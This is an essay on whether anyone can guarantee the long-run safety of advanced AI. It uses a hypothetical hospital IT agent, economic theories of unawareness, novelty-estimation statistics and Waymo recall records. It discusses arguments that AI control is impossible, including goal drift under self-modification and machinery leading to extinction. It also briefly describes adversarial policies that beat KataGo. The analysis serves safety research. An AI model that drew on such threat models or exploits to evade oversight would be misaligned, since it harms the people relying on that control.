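# Unforeseen situations and the long-run safety of advanced AI

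## The argument and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend them to pursue. One argument in the field is that nobody can guarantee that a capable AI system will stay safe over decades of use, however well it behaves at first. The reasoning is that a system that operates for long enough, and keeps changing as it does so, will keep meeting circumstances that nobody anticipated, and some of these will lead it to do harm.

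Suppose a hospital group puts an AI agent in charge of its computer systems for thirty years. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps, reading files, running commands and using the results to choose its next action without waiting for a person. This one opens accounts for new staff, installs security updates, makes backups and buys storage. Its makers tested it for months. One of their tests checked that it closes any account that nobody has used for ninety days, which is sound practice because intruders exploit forgotten accounts. In year eleven the group builds a ward that is used only in epidemics, and the ward's medicine cabinets log in through their own accounts. After a quiet winter the agent closes those accounts. It makes this mistake because the testers never considered such a ward, not because of a bug in the code or an attack. The mistake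 will come to light when the next epidemic fills the ward.

The general argument has four steps:

1. Unforeseen situations keep arising for as long as the system operates.
2. Some of them lead to serious harm.
3. Over long operation the cumulative risk therefore becomes unacceptable, or nobody can put a limit on it.
4. So nobody can guarantee the system's long-run safety.

An *unforeseen situation* is a circumstance that a system's designers neither listed nor provided for when they judged the system safe. *Cumulative risk* is the chance of at least one serious failure over a period of operation, such as the agent's thirty years. The *hazard* is the chance of a first serious failure in the next year (or the next step), given that none has happened yet. A *guarantee* is a justified upper limit on cumulative risk over a stated period, under stated assumptions. For example, "The chance that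 this agent causes a death within thirty years is below one in a thousand, provided nobody replaces the underlying model" would be a guarantee if someone had good grounds for it.

A guarantee in this sense does not require zero risk. If it did, the argument would be far too easy to win, since even the bridges and medicines people use carry some risk.

The steps need different kinds of support. Step 1 is a forecast about the world and the system. Step 2 is a causal claim, because a surprise does damage only in combination with the system's response, and most surprises probably do none. Step 3 doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2, because harmful surprises might keep arising but become rarer so quickly that the total risk stays small. Step 4 follows from step 3 more or less by the definition of a guarantee, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a fault in the first three steps.

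### What can change after the tests

Developers make a modern AI model by *training* it, which means running enormous amounts of text and practice tasks through it and gradually adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers score well. *Deployment* is the stage at which people use the model. Much of the evidence for calling a system safe comes from before deployment, and the argument concerns how long that evidence remains reliable.

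Among other things, the developers try to establish a system's *alignment*, the degree to which the goals it pursues match what its makers and users intend. Alignment alone is not enough in the hospital case. An agent with exactly the right goal, to keep the hospital's systems secure and working, could still have closed the accounts because it did not know what they were for.

Engineers call the problem with the new ward a *distribution shift*, meaning a difference between the conditions in which they trained or tested a system and those in which it now operates. In statistics, a distribution is a range of cases together with how often each one occurs. The shift at the hospital came from outside the system, through a decision by the hospital's managers. A *self-caused shift* results from the system's own actions or from changes it makes to itself. For example, if the agent closes accounts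 too readily, nurses may start sharing passwords, and the login records it relies on will no longer show who did what.

*Self-modification* means a system changing its own code, weights, memory or successors. The definition is deliberately broad, covering both an agent that consults its own notes a week later and one that designs its own replacement. Computer scientists have been interested in the more dramatic end for decades. Yampolskiy (2015) quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who expected "a rapid evolutionary process" once programs had a genuine capacity to improve themselves. Self-modification makes long-run safety difficult because the tests examined an earlier version of the system. A comment on *imagine a world where minds run on physics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how this could go wrong without any single large error. A program builds a slightly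 suboptimal successor, which then does something a little bit stupid, and by the trillionth step the result is a catastrophe. The commenter calls this "the problem of stable goal systems".

No agent in late 2026 has a record anywhere near thirty years long, and the usual measure of what agents can do alone is in hours. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on tasks, most of them in software, and then works out a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27 hours measure how long such tasks take people, not how long an agent can safely run unattended, and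 at that length half the attempts fail. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a plausible error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Agents do less well on everyday work than on benchmarks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours unaided. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI measured on its own internal work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people there still set the research priorities and decide whether to deploy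 a system, though the company aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. The hospital's agent is therefore a projection, though perhaps not a remote one if horizons keep doubling at the present rate.

### No limit on the risk, or certain disaster

The "or" in step 3 matters a good deal to the argument. Remmelt Ellen, a writer on AI safety who believes that long-run control of AI is impossible, distinguishes two things that someone might mean by calling such control hopeless. The first, which Ellen calls the uncontainability of unsafe effects, is that nobody can establish, by any means, a sound statistical guarantee that the chance of disaster will stay below some reasonable percentage. The second, convergence on unsafe effects, is that the chance of disaster rises towards certainty over the long term and that no other trend is possible.

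Ellen has an extreme case in mind, human extinction caused by machinery that learns, maintains itself and manufactures its own parts without human help. But the distinction between the *no-bound claim* and the *certain-harm claim* works just as well for lesser harms and more ordinary systems. In their general form, the no-bound claim is that nobody can justify any acceptable upper limit on an advanced system's long-run risk, and the certain-harm claim is that the chance of serious harm tends to one as the system keeps running.

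The no-bound claim can be true when the certain-harm claim is false, because the first is about what people can know and the second is about what will happen. Suppose the hospital agent's chance of ever causing a death, however long it runs, is 2%, but nobody knows this. The engineers' test results look encouraging but do not rule out a chance of 40%, and the hospital's board will accept 5% at most. If no better evidence can be obtained, the no-bound claim is true of this agent, step 4 holds, and the board cannot have its guarantee. The certain-harm claim is still false, because such an agent has a 98% chance of never causing a death.

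The certain-harm claim can also be true when a useful safety guarantee is possible. Suppose the agent has a constant one-in-a-million chance of causing a death each year. If it runs forever, the chance of a death tends to one, so the certain-harm claim is true. Over thirty years, though, the risk is about three in 100,000, and engineers who could demonstrate that figure could offer an excellent guarantee. The certain-harm claim rules out a guarantee with no end date, but an argument against a guarantee for thirty or three hundred years also requires a rate of harm. Ellen seems to see this, since he takes "long term" to mean infinite time in theory but decades to centuries in practice, and he cites an estimate by the theorist Forrest Landry that self-sufficient machinery would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across whole ecosystems. That estimate is a separate claim and needs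 its own evidence.

The two claims also require different refutations. A sound limit for one system over the period in question would refute the no-bound claim for that system. Refuting the certain-harm claim would require showing that the risk can level off short of certainty, which is possible in principle even if nobody can say where. Failing to find a limit is poor evidence that disaster is coming, though people readily infer "it will end badly" from "we can't show that it's safe". It is no better to conclude that "the risk is acceptable" because "disaster isn't inevitable".

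Ellen thinks the no-bound claim would be enough to settle what to do. He argues from the precautionary principle that people who cannot contain the effects of such machinery should never come near building it. This adds a premise about how to act when everyone's lives are at stake and nobody can put a limit on the odds. The premise may well be right, but it isn't among the four steps, and it looks much too strong for the hospital. The group has no thirty-year guarantee for its human administrators either, but if one of them closes the wrong accounts, a colleague can usually reopen them. The precautionary premise has force in Ellen's case because extinction can't be undone.

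### Where the argument comes from

In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, set out two options for what a proof that safe AI is impossible would have to show. It might show that an AI cannot copy itself onto new hardware, or modify itself, with knowable stability and a "bounded low cumulative failure probability" over many rounds. Or it might show that nobody can knowably tie the AI's decisions to the consequences its programmers intended, given that the AI represents those consequences in a model of the world that keeps changing as it learns. Both options concern what someone can know and bound, so in this report's terms both lead to the no-bound claim, and neither requires that the AI eventually goes wrong.

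Yudkowsky did not think anyone had the proof he was describing. He took seriously the worry that if every self-modification carried an independent chance of corrupting the system's goals, a billion modifications would make corruption close to certain. He hoped that the inside of a computer chip is predictable enough for an AI to check each change with near mathematical rigour, so that the chances would not accumulate.

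Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took the opposite view. In 2021 he observed that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable in principle. He thought researchers should settle whether it is solvable before investing in solutions, and he has since likened permanent control of a superintelligent system to a perpetual motion machine. Ellen, writing in 2023 with Landry as his mentor, went further and defended the certain-harm claim. Their theory, *substrate-needs convergence*, is that selection among the parts of a self-sufficient AI gradually pushes the world towards conditions that suit machines and kill living things.

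Many AI researchers accept neither claim, and it isn't obvious where their disagreement with Yampolskiy lies. To investigate, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract chains of reasoning, including unstated premises, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compare Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who considers the catastrophic risks overstated. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about forecasts and causes, such as how fast capability will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. LeCun starts from the premise that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, in a continuing contest that no single event decides, while Yampolskiy starts from the premise that existential risks allow no second chance.

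LeCun could grant that surprises will never stop and that some will do damage, yet still dispute step 3, because failures that people notice and repair need not add up to a catastrophe. Koçak and colleagues did not judge which man is right, and they could not have done so with their method, which identifies the premises speakers rely on but does not test whether those premises are true.

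## What counts as an unforeseen situation

The argument's first step is that unforeseen situations keep arising for as long as a system operates. This claim is too easy to defend if "unforeseen" covers every surprise, and too hard to defend if it covers only events that nobody could have imagined. Events can surprise the designers of the hospital's agent in four ways, not all of which involve an unforeseen situation.

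The mildest case is a rare event that the designers listed. Suppose they estimated that both of the hospital's power supplies would fail on the same night once in two hundred years, and gave the agent a shutdown routine for it. If it happens in year three, everyone will be surprised, but the designers foresaw it and had already counted it in the cumulative risk. They may have misjudged how likely it was, but that is a different fault from failing to foresee it.

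The epidemic ward is a new combination of familiar things. The testers knew that wards sometimes stand empty, that machines log in through accounts of their own, and that the agent closes accounts after ninety idle days. They had never put the three together. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight argued that things have a limited number of properties and that the world's endless variety comes mostly from combining them. He thought finite minds can cope with this variety because they can learn the properties. That helps testers less, because thirty yes-or-no facts about a hospital give more than a billion combinations, and trying one every second would take thirty-four years. Most of the combinations are harmless, but the testers have to guess which ones aren't.

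An event of a familiar kind can also have details that nobody predicted. Anyone who builds a program to play the board game Go knows that opponents will look for its weaknesses. KataGo plays Go at a superhuman level, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents that beat it in more than 97% of games. These opponents win by luring KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing well, and human experts can learn to do the same without a computer. The weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack, so designers can know about an event and still fail to provide for it. Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli (2002), in *Unforeseen contingencies*, modelled a similar difficulty with contracts. The people in their model know an event's consequences and its probability, but every description they can write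 of it leaves out features that matter. A designer's list of dangers is also made of descriptions, so it can have the same gaps.

The last kind of unforeseen situation is an event outside every model in use. Knight mentions occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that he hardly wanted to call missing them an error of judgement. Examples have to come from the past or from fiction, because anyone who can describe a future one has already begun to foresee it. *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) retells a story about a scientist who runs a routine experiment and has never considered that the ozone layer might be disintegrating. If it is, an odd result will lead her to discover this, but otherwise she will never realise that she had overlooked the possibility. Hammond (2025) thinks that even economists' models of such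 oversights don't go far enough, because they usually assume a single space of possibilities that contains everything. He instead uses decision trees that grow in ways nobody can model in full detail.

New combinations and unpredicted details are enough for Step 1, and they are much more common than truly revolutionary events, so the rarity of those events does little to weaken the argument.

### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

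Knight reserved "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" where nobody can form such a group, "because the situation dealt with is in a high degree unique". In his example, a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory makes an estimate and judges how good it is, but does neither by counting similar cases.

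The thirty-year risk of the hospital's agent is uncertain in Knight's sense, since nobody has run a group of such agents for thirty years. But Knight did not think the line between risk and uncertainty was sharp. He wrote that nothing is absolutely unique, and that people can always group cases into a class if they accept a loose enough similarity. They can also check how often a person's judgements have been right in other situations. An engineer's good forecasting record therefore gives the hospital's board some reason for confidence, although the record can only include forecasts whose dates have passed.

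The manufacturer knows roughly what might go wrong, but the idea of an epidemic ward had never occurred to the hospital's testers. Economists call this *unawareness*. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, distinguishes it from two older notions, risk and ambiguity. Under risk, people conceive of all the relevant possibilities and can assign them probabilities. Under ambiguity, his term for Knight's uncertainty, they conceive of all the possibilities but struggle to assign probabilities. Under unawareness, they do not conceive of all the possibilities.

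Being unaware of an event is also different from giving it a probability of zero. In their survey, Dekel and colleagues distinguish the two by how a person responds to being told that the event "might or might not happen", which carries no information about how likely it is. Someone who had considered the event and ruled it out has no reason to change plans, but someone who had never thought of it may well do so. Dekel and colleagues add that an unforeseen contingency need not be inconceivable. People could typically have thought of it given enough time, but didn't.

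The same three economists proved, in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998), that the usual mathematics of knowledge has no room for this condition. The usual model starts from a complete list of possible states of the world, Ω, and treats an event E as a set of those states. K(E) is the set of states in which a person knows that E has occurred, U(E) is the set in which she is unaware of E, and ¬ means "not". They impose three conditions:

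- If she is unaware of E, she does not know E, and she does not know that she does not know it: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E).
- She never knows that she is unaware of a specific event: KU(E) = ∅.
- If she is unaware of E, she is unaware of being unaware of it: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).

Now add the standard assumption that she always knows that some state on the list is the true one, K(Ω) = Ω. It follows that

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

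If she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of that unawareness, so she does not know that she does not know about this unawareness. But nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a specific thing, so "she does not know about this unawareness" is true in every state on the list, and she knows whatever is true in every state. This contradiction means that there is no state in which she is unaware of anything. The problem arises because the same list describes the world for both the analyst and the person. Later models, which Schipper surveys, avoid the result by adding structure, for example by giving each person a smaller list of their own.

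People can therefore still reason about unawareness, but the theorem should make them suspicious of a safety assessment that consists of a table of scenarios with probabilities adding up to 100%. Such a table has no row for whatever the assessors missed. They can add a row for "something else", but its probability will be the kind of estimate Knight's manufacturer makes.

Dekel and colleagues find it quite plausible that a person knows there is something she is unaware of. She can't know what that thing is. So the fact that defenders of step 1 cannot name the next unforeseen situation is neither an objection to step 1 nor evidence for it.

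People can prepare for things they cannot name. In *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies*, Kreps (1992) proposed detecting whether someone expects surprises by asking how much flexibility they want to keep. For example, a person might choose a menu today and order dinner from it in several months. If they knew exactly what they would want, a menu with fish and steak would be worth no more to them than one with only their preferred dish. If they would rather have both on the menu than either alone, they must think their preference could change. The hospital would keep the same sort of flexibility if it had the agent suspend idle accounts for a year before deleting them, and people can see the value of that without imagining an epidemic ward.

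In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, a later paper on Kreps's idea, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini describe it as replacing unforeseen events in the world with foreseen payoffs. A person who can't list what might happen may still be able to list how well or badly things could turn out for her. The three economists take no position on whether such a person still faces any truly unforeseen contingencies.

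### Unforeseen by whom?

The economist Oliver Hart once planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations would forbid the driveway where he wanted it. The city's officials presumably would have foreseen this. In an example from Schipper, both parties have missed something. Someone offers to buy a firm worth $100 a share. Only the owner has thought of a lawsuit that would take $20 off the price, and only the buyer has thought of an invention that would add $20. Each knows that the other is missing something.

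The hospital managers who built the epidemic ward foresaw it, but the agent's designers did not. The ward still counts as unforeseen, because a guarantee depends on the designers' judgement when they gave it. If they learn about the ward in year eleven and reassess the agent, the ward counts as foreseen for the new assessment.

The agent may foresee things that its designers did not. It might read the building plans, notice the medicine cabinets, and ask a manager before closing the accounts. The ward would still be an unforeseen situation, but a harmless one. Conversely, the designers might have thought of epidemic wards and arranged for a technician to protect the accounts, without giving the agent any information about them. If the technician forgets, the agent will do the same damage in a situation that the designers foresaw.

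Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that people cannot precisely and consistently predict which actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

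The proof needs the qualification "without machine aid", which appears in Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an encyclopedia article on alignment theory. Someone who runs a copy of a chess program on a second computer can predict its moves exactly but will still play badly without that computer. The copy is of limited help, though, because it only shows how the program responds to positions people give it. Running a copy of the hospital's agent would not have shown testers what it would do in a ward they never thought to simulate.

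Even with the qualification, calling a situation unforeseen implies little about its outcome. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not predict its next move, but they knew that it would try to win and had good reason to think that it would succeed. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. On every turn, you estimate the probability of each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are the same for both players, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. Your expectation about the result must therefore come from knowing how Deep Blue chooses its moves, rather than from your guesses about the individual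 moves.

Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict outcomes with some statistical confidence, but argues that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. The side effects are a real problem. People only wanted Deep Blue to win, whereas the hospital's agent could keep intruders out as intended and still lock the nurses out of the medicine cabinets. But the number of bad paths is weak evidence about which path a system will take, since most sequences of chess moves are also terrible and Deep Blue avoided them.

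Predictions about outcomes can also fail. The prediction that KataGo will beat a weak player holds only for familiar kinds of weak player, though it would have seemed very safe before Wang and colleagues did their work. Predictions about what a system cannot do may be more reliable. As long as access controls keep the hospital's agent from using the infusion pumps, an engineer can predict that it will not change a dose through them, without having to predict its individual actions.

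Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI" impossible forever, though people can still build safer AI. This conclusion does not rule out a guarantee as defined earlier, which allows for some risk. His argument does support part of step 1. If designers can't predict an agent's actions, they can't list all the circumstances those actions will create.

### Providing for what nobody has listed

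The obvious response is for designers to add a *catch-all provision*, such as "if anything unfamiliar happens, stop and ask a person". This lets them provide for a class of situations without foreseeing any particular one, much as the drafters of a constitution use vague wording because they expect circumstances they can't describe. Any situation the provision successfully catches has been provided for, so it no longer counts as unforeseen. If the provision caught everything, step 1 would be false.

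It has to meet two requirements, and the first is that the system recognises unfamiliarity. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that asks a mentor for help when its situation is unlike anything in its experience. The paper treats similarity as a distance between situations and assumes that knowledge transfers well between near ones and less reliably between distant ones. Under those and some standard assumptions, the agent performs nearly as well as its mentor and gradually needs less help, even when some errors are irreparable. The result is impressive, but it depends heavily on how distance is measured. By any measure based on login records, the ward's accounts looked just like the thousands of idle accounts the hospital's agent had already closed, so the agent would not have stopped.

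*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, a 2020 paper, describes an agent that assumes the worst among the explanations it finds plausible. With a probability as high as its designers like, the agent avoids causing any unprecedented event within a class they choose, and they do not have to define "bad". Such an agent might not have locked the ward's nurses out of the medicine cabinet, because no agent had done that before. But it is an idealisation, and the paper offers no practical algorithm for a powerful version.

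It must also be safe to stop, and someone competent must answer. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) makes a strong case for having a supervisor to ask, since learning by trial and error works only if no error is catastrophic. An hour's pause does no harm in most of the hospital agent's work. But if the agent pauses halfway through moving the patient records to new storage, doctors may be without them until somebody wakes up. Experiments are needed to find out how often real systems stop when they should.

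### A test for borderline cases

Whether designers foresaw a situation depends on how much detail its description includes. "Something may go wrong" covers everything, but no list of foreseen situations includes the exact date and the names of the people involved. A usable test therefore has to fix the level of detail. The "might or might not happen" message from Dekel and colleagues can be adapted to do this.

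A situation is unforeseen if the designers, told about it on the day they judged the system safe, would have had to check their design, rather than point to an entry in their list or a provision that already dealt with it. They would be told that the situation might or might not arise, with just enough detail to include the feature that makes it dangerous.

Suppose the designers expected intruders to send the agent forged requests for passwords, so they had it confirm every such request by telephoning the head of IT. In year six, an intruder diverts the call and imitates her voice. This situation is unforeseen, even though the designers expected forged requests, because the danger lies in the imitated voice. If they had known the voice might not be genuine, they would have immediately reworked the confirmation step.

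In year nine a solar storm cuts off both of the hospital's data centres. Nobody on the design team had considered solar storms, but they had written that if both centres become unreachable for any reason, the wards switch to paper records and the agent changes nothing until a person restarts it. If told that a solar storm might cut off both centres, the designers would point to that provision. The agent can easily detect that the centres are unreachable, and the wards can work on paper for a while, so the provision meets both requirements and the situation is foreseen. If the storm also erased the backups, the designers would need another provision to cover that.

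## Whether the world keeps producing new situations

Suppose for now that the hospital's agent never changes, because nobody retrains it and it keeps no notes, and that its actions have no lasting effect on the hospital. Step 1 then depends on whether the hospital and the world around it will keep producing situations the designers did not plan for. Statisticians have studied a version of this problem since the 1940s, and driverless cars now provide a real-world record to compare with their answers.

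### The chance that the next event is new

While breaking German Enigma ciphers at Bletchley Park, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to estimate the chance that the next event in a record will be of a kind that has not appeared before. The *Good–Turing estimate* puts this chance at roughly the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, divided by the total number of events.

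Say the agent has logged 10,000 events, and 200 kinds of event appear in the log only once. One might be a visiting chaplain who needs an account for a day, and another a printer with an expired security certificate. The estimated chance that the next event will be of a new kind is 200/10,000, or about 2%.

This works because an event that is the only one of its kind in the log is new relative to the other 9,999. Exactly 200 of the 10,000 events fit that description, and the next event comes from the same hospital, so it should be new about as often. If kind *i* turns up with probability pᵢ, the average chance that the event after the first *n* is new is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once in *n* events is Σ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing this by *n* gives almost the same sum.

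A safety assessment could use this figure in its row for "something else", since the estimate requires no idea of what the new things will be. But the figure applies only to the next event, and the hospital's board is asking about thirty years. Alexander Steven Corbet had a similar problem in the early 1940s. He had trapped butterflies in British Malaya for two years and wanted to know how many new species he would find in another two. A good estimate is the number of species caught once, minus the number caught twice, plus the number caught three times, and so on. This formula becomes very unstable for periods much longer than the original one. Later methods can forecast somewhat further ahead, but none can use one year's log to forecast thirty years without assuming something about how common the rare kinds are.

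The estimate also assumes that future events come from the same mix as past ones, so a distribution shift makes it unreliable. It also depends on what people count as a kind of event. If the staff sort events by their exact time, every event is new, but if they sort them into "logins" and "everything else", no event will ever be new. The epidemic ward's accounts, for example, would have been logged as ordinary idle accounts, so the 2% estimate would have left out the surprise that caused the trouble.

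### Whether novelty slows down or stops

One common assumption about rare kinds is *Heaps' law*, which researchers first noticed when counting the distinct words in ever longer texts. It puts the number of distinct kinds seen after *t* events at

D(t) = K·t^β,

where K is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. Take K = 1 and β = 0.5, so that the number of kinds is the square root of the number of events. A million operations then show 1,000 kinds, and a hundred million show 10,000. At the millionth operation, the chance that the next one is new is about 1 in 2,000, and at the hundred millionth it is about 1 in 20,000. Novelty keeps slowing, but it never stops.

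Now imagine a hospital where only 1,000 kinds of event are possible, all equally common. After 1,000 operations, the chance that the next one brings a new kind of event is still about 37%. After 10,000 it is about 1 in 22,000, and by the millionth operation the agent has almost certainly seen all 1,000 kinds. Step 1 is false for this hospital, provided the designers have used the log to update their list.

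An agent can tell the two hospitals apart by how many kinds of event it has seen only once. After a million operations, it has seen about 1,000 kinds in either hospital. Under Heaps' law with β = 0.5, about half of those kinds have appeared once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next event is of a new kind is 500 in a million, the same 1 in 2,000 as before. In the finite hospital, each kind has appeared about a thousand times, so none has appeared only once.

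Real hospitals presumably have finitely many kinds of event at any sensible level of detail, but the number can be very large. The thirty yes-or-no facts mentioned earlier allow more than a billion combinations, and a thirty-year deployment could end with most of the rare ones still unseen. The important quantity is the total probability of all the kinds too rare to have turned up yet.

The outlook is worse than these curves suggest, for two reasons. First, both curves are based on a fixed set of kinds of event, but hospitals buy new machines, governments pass new rules and diseases evolve. If outside change adds one new kind of event a month, the rate of new kinds can't fall below that, however long the agent has been running. Second, the curves show new kinds per operation, but the public experiences them per year. Suppose a company's total operations quadruple every year. Under Heaps'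 law with β = 0.5, the number of kinds it has met doubles every year, so each year brings more new kinds than the last even though each operation is less likely to produce one.

### Koopman's heavy tail

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years. He worries most about a *heavy tail*, meaning many rare events that are individually negligible but together make up a substantial share of the risk. In lecture slides, Koopman (2018) describes two imaginary cases in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average and its makers test it for a billion miles.

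In the first case there are 100 possible surprises, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The makers see each one about ten times during testing and, with luck, fix them all. In the second there are 100,000 possible surprises, each occurring once every 100 billion miles, and testing reveals only about 1% of them. Fixing those takes a huge amount of good engineering but raises the average distance between unsafe surprises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

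The makers could find out which case they are in by applying Good–Turing to their list of surprises. Each test produces about 1,000 surprises. In the first case, almost no kind appears just once, so the next surprise will very probably be familiar. In the second, about 990 kinds appear just once, so the next surprise has about a 99% chance of being new. A development team that never sees the same surprise twice should be alarmed, though I suspect it is easy to mistake this pattern for good progress on fixing bugs.

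The blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that if surprises have a heavy tail, repeatedly driving, failing and fixing may never make a car acceptably safe, so the car also needs to detect when it is facing a surprise and stay safe while uncertain. Industry standards were not written with this in mind. Koopman and Widen point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that the standards' terminology emphasises reducing the risk from specifically identified hazards and assumes that a human supervises the vehicle.

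In 2018 Koopman suggested, with a question mark, that real roads resemble the second case. By 2026 he was much more confident. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he writes that the number of edge cases is infinite for practical purposes, mainly because ordinary things combine in so many ways. For example, a car at a stop sign may see a person with a hand on the pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should wait for the person to cross and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding up the pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent set of training data includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but what the car should do depends on whether the pole is fixed or held.

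This is a good reason to expect a heavy tail, but Koopman doesn't measure one, and he says he meant the essay to give intuition rather than mathematical rigour. His definition of an edge case also makes his position hard to test. He counts anything under-represented in the training data, and says that whenever a car without an equipment fault makes a mistake, it has by definition met an edge case, so every such mistake confirms his position. Unforeseen situations are a narrower category, because designers may know about something that their training data barely includes.

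### What has surprised driverless cars

The best public record comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company must report crashes and safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. A Waymo recall is usually a software update or a change in where the cars may drive. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) counts the June 2026 recall as the company's sixth. Earlier recalls dealt with telephone poles, chains and gates, school buses, and floods.

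NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an oddly specific problem with school buses. Waymo's cars correctly stopped for a bus but sometimes set off again before it had switched off its flashing lights or folded away its stop arm. Waymo updated the software. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA began investigating in November 2026 whether the update had failed, since most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

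On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. This happened in San Antonio and nobody was hurt, according to Electrek's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis over flooded road incident, deploying OTA software fix* (2026). The designers had evidently thought about floods, since the car could recognise one, but they had not provided for a flood on a faster road where slowing down isn't enough. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of such floods. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) calls this an interim remedy and says a final one was still in development.

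Freeway construction has given Waymo the most trouble. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving and made changes, but on 18 May seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The cars had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again. By 29 June it had given every driverless car new software that recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car near them. It also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that entered one.

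That did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. A day after three cars drove into a construction zone, another briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the state cited repeated entries into construction zones despite Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere and recalled all 4,488 of its cars, with no final fix yet available.

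A second November recall is more like the epidemic ward example. A Waymo car was following an officer's hand signals at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and it had a collision. Officers, hand signals and blocked views are all familiar, but the software needed a specific provision for the combination. Waymo finished updating it on 6 November.

These events were new combinations or unpredicted details of things every driver knows about, and none was revolutionary in Knight's sense. This is to be expected if such cases are the main source of unforeseen situations. The closed-lane failures, like KataGo's weakness, also persisted after an attempt to fix them. Whether anything new happened in October depends on how finely situations are classified, since "closed freeway lane" can be treated as a single familiar kind, but someone who looks at the details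 might count several new kinds.

The recalls cannot show whether new situations are becoming less frequent. There are too few to fit a curve, and they include only surprises that went badly enough to need a recall, so nobody outside Waymo can calculate a Good–Turing estimate from them. The fleet was also growing quickly, so surprises per year could easily have risen while surprises per mile fell. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles running software from before November 2024, compared with 4,488 in the recalls two years later.

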